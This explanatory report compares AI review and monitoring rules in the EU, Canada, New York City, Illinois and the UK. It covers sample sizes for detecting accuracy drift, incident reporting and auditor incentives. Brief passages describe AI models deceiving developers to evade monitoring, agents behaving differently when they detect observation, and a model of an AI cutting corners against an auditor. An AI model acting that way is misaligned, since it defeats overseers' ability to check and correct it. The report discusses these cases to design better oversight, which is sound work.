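The department chooses the reviewers, who may come from government, universities, civil society or private companies. They normally need five years of relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include payment for the review. The guide recommends choosing reviewers from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems, since each would have a reason to be lenient.

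The Government of Canada expects reviewers to assess the questionnaire and supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". A reviewer could therefore accept the benefits team's 40% figure without calculating the 2.7 ratio. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. It also sends the report and its response to the senior official responsible for the programme, who considers them before launch and may reject a recommendation.

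Approval by senior officials or ministers can add another check. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required the department's top official to approve level 3 systems and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve level 4 systems. These approvers are further from the project team, but they depend on the reviewers for technical judgement.

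### Yearly audits in New York City and Illinois

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the auditor in rules it adopted in 2023. An independent auditor is a person or group able to exercise objective and impartial judgement on everything within the scope of the audit. The definition excludes anyone who

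- has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the employer that wants to use the tool or with its vendor;
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

Under Local Law 144, an employer can still choose and pay the auditor. It can also keep using the tool after a bad result, because the law requires an audit but sets no passing score. Other laws against discrimination still apply. Employers' compliance is a separate problem.

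Illinois requires yearly audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already passed safety laws for such companies, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

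The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies to developers of these models if they and their affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among these developers.

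From 1 January 2028 each of these companies must follow and publish a safety framework. It describes how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model's helping somebody to make a biological weapon. The company must hire an auditor every year from the same date, or from 90 days after it first meets the thresholds if that is later. The auditor reports on

- whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on its framework and disclosures;
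- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to improve;
- the company's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior staff in charge real power;
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies or notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns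 allow.

The audit tests whether a company follows the rules but doesn't directly test whether its models are safe. Each company writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company with lenient thresholds could pass. A company can also launch a model between audits. At launch, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved, but the Act sets no minimum.

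The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company may comply with federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent instead of the state's own rules, but the federal rules must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

| Rule | Who reviews before use | Who allows the launch | Later checks |
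|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most stand-alone systems | The provider | The provider | New self-assessment after a substantial modification |
| EU, biometric systems that don't fully follow standards | A notified body or public authority | The same body or authority | Periodic outside audits |
| US federal, high-impact AI | Someone not involved in development, who may work for the agency | An agency official who accepts the risk | Reassessment on the agency's own schedule |
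| Canada, levels 2 to 4 | One or more experts whom the department picks | Senior officials | Reviews by the department |
| New York City, hiring tools | An independent auditor | The employer | An outside audit every year |
| Illinois, large frontier developers | The developer | The developer | An outside audit every year from 2028 |

### Organisations that classify their own systems

Most of these rules depend on how the organisation classifies its own system, so it may be able to avoid an outside review by choosing a classification that doesn't require one. It can do this in good faith, as the benefits team did when it lowered its likelihood mark from 4 to 3.

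The AI Act creates such an opportunity in Article 6(3). A system in an Annex III area escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes having no material influence on decisions. The provider must show that the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing a person's judgement, unless a person properly reviews the result;
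- prepares material for somebody else's assessment.

Suppose a company sells a benefits office a program that summarises the documents in each claim. The company could call this preparatory work and conclude that the program is not high-risk. But if the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, the official may refuse a valid claim without knowing the letter exists. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the program materially influences the decision, and the company is the first to judge.

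The exemption never applies to an Annex III system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. An EU agency probably could not use it for a model that ranks claimants by suspicion. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before launch, register the system in an EU database and give its assessment to national authorities if they ask. The authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

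In July, the European Union simplified its database in a way that makes it harder for outsiders to check a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk. Providers no longer have to enter a short summary of their reasons. The entry still states which of the four conditions the provider relies on, but a journalist or claimants' group can't see why the provider thinks its system meets that condition.

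The CDDO's provisional operating model for the UK lets the service owner, who is even closer to the project, set the risk tier. A technologist and a safety lead do the assessment, and the owner consults lawyers and the data protection officer, but nobody outside the service has to agree with the result. A departmental board has to approve launches at R3 and R4. Below R3, a service that fits a pre-approved pattern can launch without individual board review.

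A service owner therefore has something to gain from each step down. If the benefits model moved from R4 to R3, the owner would avoid an external fairness audit. Moving it from R3 to R2 could avoid the board too, but the owner would struggle to defend that because the model's use is listed as an R3 example. Such lists help because an outsider can compare a system with examples much more easily than with a phrase such as "material influence".

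Canada has two partial remedies. First, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, safeguards that a department adds to meet the directive don't lower the impact level, so a department can't avoid review by promising to manage the risk. Only a new questionnaire with updated information about the project can change the level. Second, the peer reviewer starts by checking the department's answers and confirming the level. If there are discrepancies, the review stops until the department has dealt with them.

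These remedies work only from level 2 upwards. A reviewer can catch the mistake when a department scores a system at 2 that should be at 4, but a system wrongly scored at 1 gets no reviewer. A central office could close much of this gap by rescoring a random sample of level 1 systems, which would take far less work than reviewing all of them.

US agencies must similarly decide whether a system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision, and an agency can always point out that officials also consider other evidence. New York employers decide whether their tool carries enough weight in hiring to fall under Local Law 144. Illinois leaves less room for argument because its test uses numbers for operations and revenue, but it imposes no audit duty on a smaller company with a dangerous model.

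### The case for self-assessment

The AI Act's preamble gives mainly practical reasons for the EU's choice. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but stand-alone AI poses different kinds of risk, so the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Under Article 43, the European Commission can extend notified-body assessment to other Annex III systems after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

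The shortage of assessors is a serious objection to compulsory review. Canada's guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review. A reviewer who spends two months on each system, one at a time, finishes six a year, so an agency with 60 systems would need ten reviewers to examine them all annually. If only six are in the top tier, one reviewer could cover those. These numbers support reserving outside review for the riskiest systems, but doing so makes the agency's choice of tier more important.

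Langevin argues that well-funded US agencies can build sound review processes while smaller ones may struggle, including some whose systems matter most to poor people. A rule that requires an expert reviewer will produce weak reviews if the agency can't recognise or afford an expert. Langevin sees this unequal capacity as a reason against giving each agency wide discretion, because people would then be unevenly protected, whereas a defender of self-assessment would draw the opposite conclusion.

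Critics can also reply that weak demand contributes to the shortage. A notified body has little reason to hire specialists in benefits or recruitment software while providers of such software don't have to use a notified body. If the Commission waits for capacity before it requires outside review, it may wait a long time. Illinois passed the requirement first and delayed its start, which gives auditors roughly a year and a half to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Nobody will know until at least 2028 whether enough competent firms exist.

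Another argument for self-assessment is cost. The provider pays the notified body's fees and may lose months of sales, and both are harder on a small company than a large one. The European Union postponed its requirements partly because compliance had proved more burdensome than it expected. But a missed fault often harms people other than the organisation that saved the fee. In the benefits example, the agency would save the price of a review, while 3,000 people with valid claims would wait for their money.

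Insiders also have better and earlier access to a system, but legal powers can give outside reviewers more access. Notified bodies can demand data and run tests, and Illinois auditors can read unredacted documents. The earlier Canadian directive required the government to keep the right to test proprietary systems and to authorise outsiders to audit them.

A defender of the EU's approach could add that a provider that assesses itself still signs a declaration, keeps documents for inspectors and risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine may make a provider more careful than a friendly reviewer would. It works best for faults that an authority can easily discover and correct after launch. But rejected applicants and delayed claimants rarely see enough cases to notice a pattern, so an authority that waits for complaints may never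 investigate.

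## How continuous monitoring requirements are set

An authority that waits for complaints will miss faults that no single claimant can see, so the organisation running a system has to look for them itself. Suppose the benefits agency rebuilds its model, passes a second pilot and launches the system. Its risk assessment promises that staff will "monitor fairness regularly and escalate significant issues". It would be hard to show that the agency had broken this promise, because it contains no measure, limit or date. A monitoring duty that an outsider can check has six parts.

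| Part | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| What staff measure | Fairness | How often honest claimants face an investigation, for disabled people and for everyone else |
| Threshold | An acceptable difference | Disabled claimants at most 1.25 times as likely |
| Frequency | Regularly | Every month, using closed investigations and random checks of other claims |
| Trigger for a fresh assessment | Significant change | Any change to the model, its inputs or the investigators' screen |
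| Power to pause | Management | A named duty manager, without the project director's consent |
| Who sees the results | Relevant stakeholders | The statistician and the board, on the same day as the project team |

Official rules usually settle some of these parts and leave the organisation to decide the rest.

### What staff measure, and against what threshold

The EU's AI Act splits monitoring between the provider and the deployer. *Article 72*, as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data should let the provider check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider also writes a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the technical documentation. The article sets no performance measure or numerical threshold. In July, the EU removed the European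 Commission's power to impose a standard template for the plan, to give providers more flexibility. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

Deployers monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The provider therefore greatly influences what its customers look for. If the instructions for a scan-reading system don't mention comparing results for men and women, a hospital could follow them and never make the comparison.

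US banks choose their own monitoring measures and thresholds. Under SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, banks monitor a model to evaluate whether it still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. In Illinois, large frontier developers define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

The UK's provisional operating model is much more specific. The CDDO sets four minimum standards, or floors, for each risk tier.

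| Measure | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs on a test set | At least 70% | At least 85% | At least 92% | At least 95% |
| Largest gap in accuracy between protected groups | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Unsupported claims in answers | At most 10% | At most 5% | At most 2% | At most 1% |
| Correct refusals of unsafe or out-of-scope requests | At least 80% | At least 90% | At least 95% | At least 98% |

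A service that falls below a floor must pause. If it is above the floor but below its higher "green" threshold, it must fix the problem. Departments can set stricter floors, but they need the AI Governance Board's approval to relax them.

A precise threshold can still be set on the wrong measure. If the model counts as correct when it flags a claim that turns out to be wrong or leaves a sound claim alone, then in the benefits agency's first pilot it was correct on 93% of claims from disabled people and 94.25% of claims from everyone else. This gap of 1.25 points is well within the R4 limit, yet honest disabled claimants were 2.7 times as likely as other honest claimants to face an investigation. The model's overall accuracy was 94%, just below the R4 floor. A model that never flagged anybody would have caught no fraud, but it would have scored 95% with no gap between the groups, because 95%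 of the claims in each group were sound.

The CDDO measures accuracy on a "golden / held-out set" of cases with known answers that developers kept out of training. If neither the model nor the test set changes, the score will barely move, however much this year's claims differ from last year's. The accuracy floor can therefore miss drift, a change in a system's inputs, setting or behaviour that makes earlier test results a poor guide. Staff need figures from live cases to catch drift. The operating model separately requires live dashboards for accuracy and fairness, with thresholds that the team defines before launch.

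### How often staff check, and which changes need a new assessment

Under SR 26-2, the frequency and scope of monitoring reports depend on the type of model, the availability of new data or methods, and the model's materiality. Materiality combines exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio a model affects, with the importance of the model's purpose. A model that prices $20 billion of mortgages would get frequent, detailed reports. For a model that chooses who receives a leaflet, the bank might only record that it exists, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

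This is a sensible way to allocate attention, but the regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A small loan programme could therefore rank low even if its model wrongly rejected many applicants. A benefits agency that copied the method would need to consider harm to claimants as well as financial losses.

In Illinois, large frontier developers must send the state's emergency management agency a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The company and the agency can agree on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential. Developers must summarise their assessments, but the requirement does not specify which tests they should run.

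The UK operating model combines a calendar with a list of changes. An R4 service needs re-certification every quarter, and five kinds of change require further checks at every tier:

- a new prompt or configuration
- retraining or fine-tuning
- a new version of the department's own model
- a change to a supplier's model
- an update to the documents that the system searches for answers

The checks become stricter as the tier rises. After retraining, an R1 team compares the results with a baseline, while an R4 service needs independent revalidation. Teams at every tier must record every change, under a rule of "no silent updates".

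US medical device rules let a manufacturer agree on changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. A company with a predetermined change control plan can update its AI software without a new marketing application for each covered change, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application. *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) says the plan should describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA's final guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

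The maker of software that finds lung tumours might write a change control plan for retraining it every year on images from newer scanners. The plan could allow a release only if the new version finds at least as many tumours as the old one on a fixed set of scans, without raising more false alarms. The regulator would see this criterion before anybody knew whether the new version met it, so the company couldn't pick a convenient test afterwards. But a change control plan covers only the manufacturer's changes to the software. If a hospital starts to treat much older patients, the software may become less accurate without any update, and only monitoring at the hospital will show it.

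### Who can pause a system

Under the AI Act, if a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the relevant authority without undue delay. The Act also requires the people who oversee the system to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The UK operating model calls for a named person who can pause, disable or override any AI component. After a supplier's change, only the senior responsible owner can restart an R4 service. Under SR 26-2, by contrast, how a bank responds to a failing model depends on its own policy. The bank may rebuild the model or apply an "overlay", a manual adjustment to its output. In Illinois, each large developer describes in its own framework how it will respond to a critical safety incident.

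Someone with the power to pause a system may be reluctant to do so. In the UK model, the service owner is accountable for monitoring and incidents, and would probably also have to explain the backlog if the service stopped. In the benefits example, a pause might itself cause harm by delaying thousands of payments. The operating model partly addresses this problem by requiring a tested fallback. If investigators can return to choosing claims at random, the duty manager can switch off the ranking without stopping anyone's payments.

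### Who learns about an incident, and how quickly

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | 15 days | National market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days | The same authority |
| EU AI Act | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The same authority |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
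| Illinois | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Law enforcement or a public safety authority |
| UK operating model | Incident of the highest severity | 24 hours | Senior information risk owner, data protection officer and AI Governance Board |

New York also allows frontier developers 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, as Levi and colleagues note.

The EU deadlines are outer limits. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must investigate, but it can't alter the system in a way that might obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. This rule helps independent investigators, who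 might otherwise receive a system the provider has already repaired.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider that hasn't answered within 24 hours counts as unreachable, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. The Act required final guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published the draft for consultation nearly eight weeks later, according to its notice *AI Act* (2025).

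The start date for these duties is unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 for incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives the same date for monitoring and reporting by providers of AI in regulated products. But both duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply. The EU also postponed the deployer's duties under Article 26.

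Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers a narrower set of events. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring or other controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report incidents. From 2029, the state will publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information.

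Reporting deadlines do little if an organisation doesn't monitor its system. The 72 hours in Illinois begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and the EU's 15 days begin when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. A company that reads its logs once a quarter could report an incident three months after it happened and still meet the deadline. How soon staff notice a problem depends on how often they check and how many cases they check.

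### How many cases it takes to detect a problem

Suppose the agency runs an R4 service and, each week, staff work out the right answer for 50 randomly chosen cases. If the service's true accuracy is 96%, which is above the floor, they will find three or more errors in about one week out of three, giving a measured accuracy of 94% or lower. If the agency paused the service whenever the weekly figure fell below 95%, it would repeatedly stop a system that meets the standard.

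The staff therefore need enough cases to tell a real fall from bad luck. Say they want to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of cases they need is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.92 × 0.08)) ÷ 0.03]² ≈ 383

The normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80% are 1.645 and 0.842. Collecting 383 cases at 50 a week takes nearly eight weeks.

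This calculation assumes that staff know the old accuracy exactly, choose cases at random, always label them correctly and test once. It also assumes that the cases are independent. If each week's sample has ten cases from each of five offices, and cases from the same office resemble each other slightly (a correlation of 0.05), staff need about 555 cases.

Comparing two groups takes more work because staff have to estimate both accuracies. To detect a gap between 95% and 92% with the same error rates, they need about 834 cases from each group. If one group makes up only 5% of claimants, they would have to draw about 16,700 cases at random to get 834 from it. They could stop earlier, perhaps at around 10,000, because the extra cases from the larger group make the comparison more precise. Oversampling the small group is better, with 834 cases taken from each group for a total of 1,668. Staff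 then have to weight each group by its share of claimants when they calculate overall accuracy.

At 50 cases a week, staff would need 33 weeks to get even 1,668 cases. An R4 service needs re-certification every 13 weeks. By then, they would have only 650 cases, or 325 from each group, which would give them a 46% chance of detecting a 3-point gap.

Showing that a service meets a standard can be harder still. If the true gap is 2 points, staff need about 7,000 cases from each group for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 3 points. If the true accuracy is 96%, they need about 2,740 cases for the same chance of showing that it is above 95%. The operating model requires R4 services to report a confidence interval for accuracy but sets no minimum sample. A team could report 95% accuracy from 38 correct cases out of 40, with an interval of about 83% to 99%. Reviewers should therefore ask for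 the counts as well as the percentage.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, staff need to review 299 cases and find no errors, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. If they find one error, they need 473 cases in total, provided they planned for this in advance. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no errors in 299 cases.

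### Repeated checks and false alarms

Repeating a test makes at least one false alarm more likely. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one over 13 independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. After a few false alarms, people may start to ignore the test's warnings.

One remedy is a sequential test, in which staff set the chance of a false alarm for the whole quarter and divide it among the checks. If they divide a 5% chance equally among 13 weekly checks, each gets about 0.4%. A single week's data will rarely trigger an alarm at that level, but evidence builds up because each check uses all the data so far. Staff can still act early if the system fails badly.

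Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, suit a system with no end date. Staff plot the number of errors each week and investigate when the number reaches a limit. If they check 50 cases a week and the system is 95% accurate, they expect an average of 2.5 errors. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, which here means eight errors. Chance alone would cause an alarm about once every six years. But staff would take 23 weeks on average to detect a fall in accuracy to 92%, because the chart treats each week separately.

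A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small, lasting changes sooner. Each week, staff add the number of errors to a running total and subtract 3, which is between the 2.5 errors they expect at 95% accuracy and the 4 they would expect at 92%. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero, and if it reaches 8, they investigate. If accuracy falls to 92%, the alarm comes after about eight weeks on average. False alarms come about once every three years, which most agencies could accept.

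The UK operating model has a cruder rule for fairness. A service must pause if live monitoring shows the gap between groups widening over two cycles. If the measurements differ only by chance, three consecutive readings will still show the gap widening one time in six. If cycles are quarterly, a real gap could also widen for six months before the rule applies.

Many organisations may not have got as far as choosing between charts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It lists baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice and treats the right monitoring frequency as an open question. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report collects practitioners' views, mainly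 about generative AI, and doesn't measure how common each problem is, but such basic questions suggest that these experts lack a standard method.

### Late, missing and altered outcomes

All these calculations use labelled cases, for which staff know the right answer. In live systems, labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. If a benefits investigation takes 12 weeks, a CUSUM that needs eight weeks of results will raise the alarm about 20 weeks after the model got worse. A lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default. The first labels can also mislead because investigators close the simplest cases first, so early results may not show how well the model handles difficult ones.

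Article 26 of the EU AI Act generally requires deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months. If a decision's outcome takes longer than that to emerge, a deployer that keeps logs only for the minimum period could delete the record before finding out whether the decision was right.

While they wait, staff can monitor the model's inputs and scores, which need no labels. If the share of claimants with missed appointments suddenly doubles, the agency can find out within days. But this doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate, since the cause might be a new booking system that records appointments differently. The inputs may also look normal while the model misses more fraud, for example if fraudsters learn to submit tidy paperwork. As a further check, staff can have experts quickly label a small random sample, though the experts will make some mistakes.

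A model's decisions sometimes alter or hide the outcomes used to evaluate it. Suppose a hospital system correctly warns that 100 patients are developing a dangerous infection, and early treatment keeps 60 of them from becoming seriously ill. The records then show 40 correct warnings and 60 apparent false alarms, so more effective treatment makes the system look less accurate. If the provider retrains it on these records, it may learn to stop warning about patients whom treatment would save. Lenders have a related problem, because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

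The benefits agency can deal with missing outcomes by checking a random sample of the claims the model didn't flag, as the statistician did in the pilot. These checks burden people who have done nothing wrong. When investigators checked 1,000 unflagged claims from disabled people, 989 were sound. The agency should keep paying people during the checks and make the checks as light as it can. A hospital can't withhold treatment to see who gets ill, but it could ask doctors to judge past cases without seeing the warnings, or compare wards that adopted the system at different times. Both methods are less certain than a random check, so the hospital should state that uncertainty beside its accuracy figure.

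### Supplier updates

A supplier's update can change a system overnight without the deployer knowing. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. The UK rule against silent updates gives little protection to a department whose contract doesn't require the supplier to give notice.

A fixed test set can quickly show whether a new version of a system performs worse, although it is poor at revealing drift. Suppose an agency runs the system every night on 500 cases with known answers. The old version got 475 right and the new one gets 460 right. If staff treated these as two separate samples, a drop at least this large would arise by chance about 2.7% of the time. Comparing the answers case by case gives stronger evidence. If the new version fails on 20 cases that the old one got right and corrects only five old mistakes, a result this lopsided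 would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. Staff have this result the next morning because they don't need to wait for new cases to be labeled. The agency has to keep the test cases secret from the supplier, which could otherwise tune its model to pass them.

Strict rules can cause long periods of downtime when models are updated often. If a supplier changes its model every month and revalidation takes two weeks, an R4 service would be switched off about half the time. Agencies will therefore want contracts that let them stay on one version while they test the next. That also gives a reviewer a stable system to examine, although the agency may have to wait longer for security fixes.

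### Agents and tasks without a fixed right answer

Monitoring is hardest for agentic AI. If the benefits agency used an agent to handle changes of address, the agent might look up a claim, write to the claimant, correct the record and arrange a payment, and several sequences of steps could be acceptable. An agent may also produce different results when it does the same task twice, so staff need to run each test several times. However, they learn less from running 50 tasks five times each than from running 250 different tasks.

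An agent with a low error rate per step can still have a high error rate per task. If an agent takes 20 independent steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes only 82% of its tasks without an error (0.99 to the power of 20). Some of those errors won't matter, and the agent may correct others. So the agency should measure the final result as well as the steps, for example by checking that the record contains the right address and that the claimant received one payment. It can also count forbidden actions, such as opening the file of someone unconnected with the request, because these are clearly wrong whatever route the agent took.

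Judging the quality of a letter to a claimant is harder. People can grade a sample against written criteria, but they make mistakes. If graders wrongly mark 2% of outputs in each direction, a system that is right 95% of the time appears to be right only 93.2% of the time, which is below the R4 floor. Having two people grade each letter independently shows how often they disagree. Some organisations use another language model as the grader, which is quicker, but staff still have to compare its marks with human ones. Rao and colleagues found no settled view on how to combine automated monitoring with human checks, and their workshop participants described long agent tasks as particularly resource-intensive.

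An agent might also behave differently when it detects monitoring. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that a model could appear cooperative under observation and pursue other goals when it expects nobody to notice. More labelled cases won't solve this if the agent can recognise which cases staff will check. The agency can make the checks harder to recognise by randomly selecting ordinary tasks after the agent has completed them, then grading them from logs that the agent can't edit.

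## When a second reviewer adds information

The benefits agency could pay a second reviewer to grade the agent's logs again, or to repeat the statistician's work on the fraud model. This is worth paying for only if the second reviewer finds faults that the first missed and reports them. Accounting researchers treat finding and reporting as separate steps. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, cites DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. By that definition, a reviewer who discovers 80% of faults but reports only half of them does no better than one who discovers 40% and reports them all.

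### What it costs to report a fault

Suppose the agency hires an outside firm, which discovers that honest disabled claimants are 2.7 times as likely to face an investigation. If the firm reports this, the agency will hire someone else next year, and the firm will lose future profits of F. If it stays quiet, it keeps F unless somebody exposes the omission, which happens with probability p. In that case the firm loses F anyway and also pays a penalty L, which covers fines, damages and business lost elsewhere. Staying quiet is worth (1 − p)F − pL on average, while reporting is worth nothing. A firm that cares only about money will therefore report the fault if

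L ≥ F × (1 − p) ÷ p

| Arrangement | Profit the agency can withhold | Chance of exposure | Smallest penalty that makes reporting pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency appoints and pays the firm | £100,000 | 5% | £1,900,000 |
| The same, with back-checks | £100,000 | 20% | £400,000 |
| A public body appoints and pays the firm, which still hopes for some side work from the agency | £10,000 | 5% | £190,000 |
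| A public body appoints and pays, with back-checks | £10,000 | 20% | £40,000 |

Many reviewers would report the fault even if the penalty were smaller or zero, because they take pride in their work. But a small firm might go bankrupt well before paying £1.9 million, and raising the fine beyond what it can pay would change nothing. Back-checks and having someone else pay the reviewer lower the penalty needed. Researchers tested both measures on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

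Legal liability raises L. Rothenberg's working paper describes the threat of investors' lawsuits as an important reason for US auditors to do good work, and notes the suggestion that reputation motivates them instead in countries where such liability barely exists. Reputation can motivate auditors only if people eventually hear about the faults they missed. But a claimant whom the agency investigated for no good reason will rarely find out that an auditor had approved the model.

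Olken's *Corruption Lecture* sets out an older calculation of the same form, from a 1974 article by Becker and Stigler. An inspector earns more than in the next-best job and loses the post if caught taking a bribe, so high pay encourages honesty. In the benefits example, future fees discourage honesty, because the agency can withdraw them after an unwelcome finding. The chance of being caught may also depend on how other inspectors behave. In Olken's simplest version, it equals the share of inspectors who are honest. If the extra pay is as large as the bribe, an inspector is better off staying honest only while more than half of all inspectors are honest. Under these conditions, a profession could stay lenient for years, and a temporary crackdown could change it permanently.

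Economists have studied who should pay for reviews mainly in the market for credit ratings. In *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) model a rating company whose effort nobody can observe. The company makes larger errors when the rated firm orders the rating than when investors do. But investors order too many ratings, and competition between rating companies lowers their fees and therefore their effort.

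There is also a case for letting the rated firm pay for its rating. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) presents a model in which investors buy ratings that reveal more about a firm's underlying condition, while firms buy ratings that also reflect how hard their managers work, which gives the managers a reason to work harder. An audit that a deployer commissions might similarly prompt more repairs while giving outsiders less information. The comparison is loose, though, because the effect on managers depends on the firm's share price, and a deployer such as a benefits agency has no shares.

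### Penalties, bounties and paired reviewers

Harsher penalties for the organisation under review can make honest auditing more expensive to secure. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) argue in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that a manager who faces a heavier punishment will offer the auditor a larger bribe. They compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but don't. The best contract may involve sending in external auditors at random. The benefits agency could do something similar by having its statistician review every system and an outside firm repeat a few of the reviews without warning.

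Heavy penalties can also make the reviewer check less. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game between an AI system that may cut corners and an auditor who decides whether to look. At the equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its behaviour alone, the two probabilities are

chance of honest work = (reward for a catch − cost of checking) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

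chance of a check = gain from cutting corners ÷ (payoff for honest work − payoff when caught)

Suppose the auditor gains 10 from a catch, loses 2 on each check and loses nothing from false alarms. The work is then honest 80% of the time. If cutting corners gains the system 5 and being caught leaves it 20 worse off, the auditor checks 25% of the time. If being caught leaves it 40 worse off instead, the auditor checks only 12.5% of the time, which offsets the stronger deterrent and keeps honesty at 80%. Reducing the auditor's loss per check from 2 to 1 raises honesty to 90%. The equilibrium is not stable, so real behaviour might circle around these figures without settling on them.

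Paying reviewers only for the faults they catch has a related flaw. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators, and see how good a regulator is before deciding whether to behave safely. A good regulator spends 1 more than a bad one. Its clients behave safely because they know it would catch them, so it collects no bounty and ends up 1 worse off than a bad regulator. Eventually, no regulator in the model invests in quality. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator, say 1.2, and withdrawing the money from any that missed unsafe behaviour. A good regulator then ends up 0.2 ahead of a bad one, which loses its payment.

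This works only if the government can discover what the regulators missed. At a payment of 1.2, quality is the better choice only if the government would discover more than five in six misses. At a payment of 5, one in five would be enough. Back-checks and generous pay can therefore partly replace each other.

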